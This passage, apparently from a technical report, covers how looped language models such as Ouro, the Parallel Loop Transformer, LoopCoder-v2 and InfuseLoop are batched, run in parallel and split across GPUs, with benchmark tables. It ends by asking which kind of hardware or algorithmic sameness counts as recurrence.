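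Bae, Fisch and colleagues estimated from a simulation that depth-wise batching could make generation two to three times as fast when combined with early exit, in which easy tokens stop after fewer passes. In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the speed of small looped models that choose a number of passes for each token. The fastest produced up to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as an ordinary transformer, with slightly worse predictions. Depth-wise batching doesn't account for all of this gain, because the models also skipped passes and had smaller caches, which left room for larger batches.

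Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, built a version for Ouro in vLLM, a widely used serving program. Their version keeps a separate queue for each pass and draws each batch from a single queue. When a request finishes a token early, its next token joins the queue for pass 1 while other requests continue to deeper passes. So requests at different passes can be in progress together, but they don't share a weight read.

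In one test with 32 requests, tokens needed 2.25 passes on average instead of four. The GPU still ran the block 823 times, compared with 1,020 times at full depth and a minimum of about 574 if every batch had been full. Partly empty batches prevented most of the possible saving. Mixing the queues could fill some of the empty places because Ouro's weights are the same at every pass, but each request would still need the cache addresses for its own pass.

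Early exit also leaves some passes without cache entries. If a token stops after pass 2, it has no keys and values for passes 3 and 4, but later tokens that run those passes need them. Mishra and colleagues have those later tokens use the entry from pass 2 instead, so one stored entry serves passes 2, 3 and 4. In the test with 32 requests, the cache was 64% of its full size. Reusing the entry changes what the model computes. On four benchmarks that require written answers, Ouro-1.4B averaged 62.9% with about three passes per token, compared with 64.2% with all four.

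Depth-wise batching by itself does not change each request's computation, apart from rounding, and it is one of the few execution techniques that depend on looping. In a transformer with 96 different layers, a request at layer 1 and another at layer 25 need different weights. With an untied copy of Ouro, the GPU would also read two sets of weights, unless the software first detected that they were duplicates.

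### Running one request's passes together

Sharing a read between passes of the same request is harder, because pass 2 needs the result of pass 1. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling*, get around this by changing which result it needs. In their Parallel Loop Transformer (PLT), pass 2 takes the pass 1 result from the previous token, which is already available. With $e_n$ for the embedding of token $n$ (the list of numbers the model looks up for it), the rule for every pass after the first is

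$$h_n^{(r)} = f\!\left(e_n + h_{n-1}^{(r-1)}\right)$$

Pass 1 simply computes $f(e_n)$.

For example, give the toy three passes and three tokens with embeddings 4, 10 and 6. Leaving out attention, and using 0 where there is no previous token, it computes:

| Decode step | Embedding | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7.75 |

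The toy gets 7.75 by adding the embedding 6 to the 7.5 that pass 2 produced one row earlier, halving the sum and adding 1. The numbers within a row don't depend on each other, so the GPU can run the three passes as a batch of three and read the weights once for the whole row.

The passes still happen in order, but that order now runs diagonally through the table, from pass 1 in step 1 to pass 2 in step 2 and pass 3 in step 3. Each move to a deeper pass waits for the next token. Wu and colleagues describe the 7.75 as the third pass of token 1, finishing two steps late, while Ekbote and colleagues describe the same kind of result as the third pass of the newest token, though the arithmetic is the same.

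But PLT's arithmetic differs from that of an ordinary looped model. Passing the third token through the original toy three times gives 4, 3 and 2.5. Part of the difference is that PLT adds the embedding again at every pass. Doing that without borrowing from the previous token would give 4, 6 and 7. PLT is therefore a new model that has to learn to use the previous token's results, and changing the serving software alone can't turn Ouro into one.

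Wu and colleagues made a second change to save memory. Later passes read the first pass's KV cache, plus a small cache of their own that covers the latest 64 tokens. A learned gate mixes the two. The team trained versions of a language model that uses 680 million of its 13 billion parameters for each token, and timed them on one GPU with four requests:

| Version | Average score | Time per token | KV cache, relative to no looping |
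|---|---|---|---|
| No looping | 34.7 | 4.8 ms | 1 |
| Two passes in sequence | 39.7 | 9.4 ms | 2 |
| Two parallel passes, separate caches | 39.6 | 5.9 ms | 2 |
| Two parallel passes, first pass's cache only | 36.2 | 4.8 ms | 1 |
| Two parallel passes, with the 64-token caches | 39.7 | 4.9 ms | 1.01 |
| Three parallel passes, with the 64-token caches | 40.8 | 5.0 ms | 1.03 |

The full two-pass version matched the sequential model's score in about half the time. Even when the GPU served 64 requests, it was only 4% slower than the model without looping.

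An ordinary transformer can also use results from the previous token. Wu and colleagues discuss StagFormer, which splits a transformer's layers into stacks and runs them in parallel, with the upper stack using the lower stack's results from the previous step. But when the stacks have different weights, the GPU has to read both sets. PLT can add a pass without another weight read because its passes share weights.

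### How many parallel passes help?

Yang and colleagues tested the design on a much larger scale with LoopCoder-v2, a family of 7-billion-parameter models for programming. They trained versions that use one to four passes, each on 18 trillion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real software problems, the score rose from 43.0% with one pass to 64.4% with two, then fell to 27.6% with three.

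Their explanation is that each additional pass does a roughly fixed amount of harm and brings a shrinking benefit. The harm comes from using the previous token's state in place of the token's own. They estimate it from the distance between neighbouring tokens' states, which stayed about the same from pass to pass. Most of the useful refinement happened in the second pass, and later passes increasingly moved the state back and forth.

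Other experiments suggest that the limit of two passes isn't inherent to parallel looping. In Ekbote and colleagues' tests, the original PLT with two passes did little better than a model without looping. They traced part of the problem to the sum $e_n + h_{n-1}^{(r-1)}$, in which the larger term could dominate. Bringing both terms to a common scale and controlling their mix recovered much of the loss. In models with 1 billion parameters, two parallel passes then predicted text better than two sequential ones, and four remained competitive. This version kept a separate full cache for every pass, so it lost PLT's memory saving.

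Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *InfuseLoop*, left the order of execution alone and gave each pass more to work with. Pass 4 in a PLT receives the previous step's result from pass 3. In InfuseLoop it receives a learned mixture of the results from passes 1, 2 and 3. All of them come from the previous step, so the passes can still run together. In the toy's third step, pass 3 could mix the earlier results 6 and 7.5. An equal mixture is 6.75, and the new state would be 7.375 instead of 7.75. (The real model also rescales the results before mixing them.)

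Sun and colleagues trained models with about 0.6 billion parameters. Lower loss means better prediction:

| Model | Loss with 4 passes | Loss with 8 passes | Average accuracy with 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential looping | 2.902 | 2.878 | 43.7% |
| PLT | 2.925 | 2.937 | 42.2% |
| InfuseLoop | 2.911 | 2.906 | 43.1% |

The same model without looping had a loss of 2.994 and an accuracy of 41.1%. From four passes to eight, PLT got worse, as LoopCoder-v2 had from two to three, and InfuseLoop improved slightly. Sequential looping still predicted best, but with eight passes it took about 7.7 times as long as InfuseLoop to generate text. This report cites no published test of InfuseLoop or of Ekbote and colleagues' fix at LoopCoder-v2's size, so it's unclear whether either would have prevented LoopCoder-v2's decline at three passes.

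Eight passes made InfuseLoop only 23% slower than the model without looping. Sun and colleagues explain this with an estimate for 32 requests of 4,096 tokens each on a GB200. Decoding needs 26.8 operations per byte read, and the chip can do 312.5 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. So memory reads still limit decoding speed, and the arithmetic units have time for the additional passes.

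The estimate depends heavily on the caches. By Sun and colleagues' figures, the keys and values for all 32 requests take up about 15 GB, while the weights take up roughly 1.2 GB. Each weight the GPU fetches serves 32 × 8 = 256 states, which is about 256 operations per byte and already close to the chip's limit. With 64 requests, the matrix multiplications would pass that limit. The decode step as a whole is therefore memory-bound with eight passes, mostly because attention reads so much, but not every part of the step would be memory-bound at every batch size.

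### Several GPUs

A single pass through a model can use several GPUs. One common method slices each weight matrix between them. With two GPUs, each could hold half of a matrix and compute 1,024 of the 2,048 numbers in Ouro's next state, and the two would then exchange their results. Engineers often run large ordinary transformers this way, and a looped model would need the same exchanges on every pass. Each weight would still be stored on only one GPU, but every pass would need weights from more than one.

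Training software often splits weights across GPUs only for storage. In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU permanently keeps a slice of the weights, and the GPUs gather the slices into a temporary full copy when they need to compute. Bae, Kim and colleagues point out that a looped model can use one gathered copy for all its passes, while a model with separate weights for each pass would have to gather each set.

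Another method puts different layers on different GPUs. Yang and colleagues used it to train LoopCoder-v2, and they kept every use of a given layer on the same GPU. This avoids sending the layer's weights, or the training updates for them, between GPUs. Applied to Ouro with two GPUs, the method could put layers 1 to 12 on one and layers 13 to 24 on the other. The state would pass back and forth until each GPU had processed it four times.

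The alternative is the four-GPU setup from earlier, in which each pass has its own chip and its own copy of the weights. It could work on four requests at once, one at each pass, but during training it would have to combine the updates to keep the copies identical.

Finally, a company can put a whole copy of the model on each GPU and divide its users among the GPUs, so each request's passes stay on one chip. Users whose requests are batched together share each read of the weights, but other users of the same model may be served by copies on different continents.

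### Which sameness matters?

On one GPU running Ouro for one person, the same weights, in the same memory cells, on the same chip, act on one person's state again and again. It makes little difference which of these facts we call component reuse. The other arrangements pull them apart. For one request's passes:

| Arrangement | Equal weights | Same weight cells | Same chip | Weight reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
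| Batching on one GPU | yes | yes | yes | one per pass, shared with other requests |
| PLT on one GPU | nearly all | yes | yes | one per decode step, shared by all passes |
| Layers divided between GPUs | yes | yes | yes, for any one layer | one per pass |
| Each pass on its own GPU | yes | no | no | one per pass |

Someone who defends component reuse has to decide which column counts. The weight cells looked like the best choice earlier, and depth-wise batching gives them some support, since the GPU can do it with one set of cells but not with four equal sets. But we can't count recurrences by counting the cells. When 32 people share a batch, the GPU has one set of weight cells and 32 histories that don't interact. To count 32 loops, we have to follow the states, which have no fixed location in memory.

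PLT is a harder case if weight cells are the chosen component. A log of its weight reads would look like that of a model without looping, with each address appearing once per token. The cells work on their own earlier results only from one decode step to the next, as they do in an ordinary transformer. PLT differs in returning a whole hidden state to the first layer along with the chosen token, but that is a fact about the algorithm, and the component view was supposed to work without such facts.

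Altering a component, as in the earlier test, gives an odd result here too. If the SM's copy of the toy's constant is 1.1 during step 3 only, the three passes give 4.1, 7.1 and 7.85. The one bad copy affects all three passes, but each is off by only 0.1 because no pass receives another's error until the next token.

On the algorithm view, batching and moving passes between GPUs are both irrelevant, because neither changes the rule that each person's states follow. PLT is a different algorithm, but it still counts as recurrent if we allow the first pass to differ from the rest. The later passes all combine a new embedding with an earlier result in the same way, while the first pass has no earlier result and reads its cache differently.

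PLT is closer than Ouro to the older recurrent networks in that each pass along the diagonal takes in a newer token, much as those networks read a sentence word by word. Butlin and colleagues' argument about the experience of change therefore applies more naturally to PLT's loop than to Ouro's. The effect is small, however, because a state moves one pass deeper with every token and leaves the loop after the last pass. A two-pass model carries it forward by only one token, and anything older has to come through attention, as in an ordinary transformer.

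Parallel passes run at the same time, which might look like progress on the physical view, but they can do so only because the designers removed the influence between them. Within a decode step, pass 3 can't affect pass 1, and pass 1 affects later passes only through the keys and values it shares with them. GPUs that each hold half of a matrix do depend on each other, since neither can start the next layer without the other's half, but they would depend on each other in the same way when running a transformer with 96 different layers.
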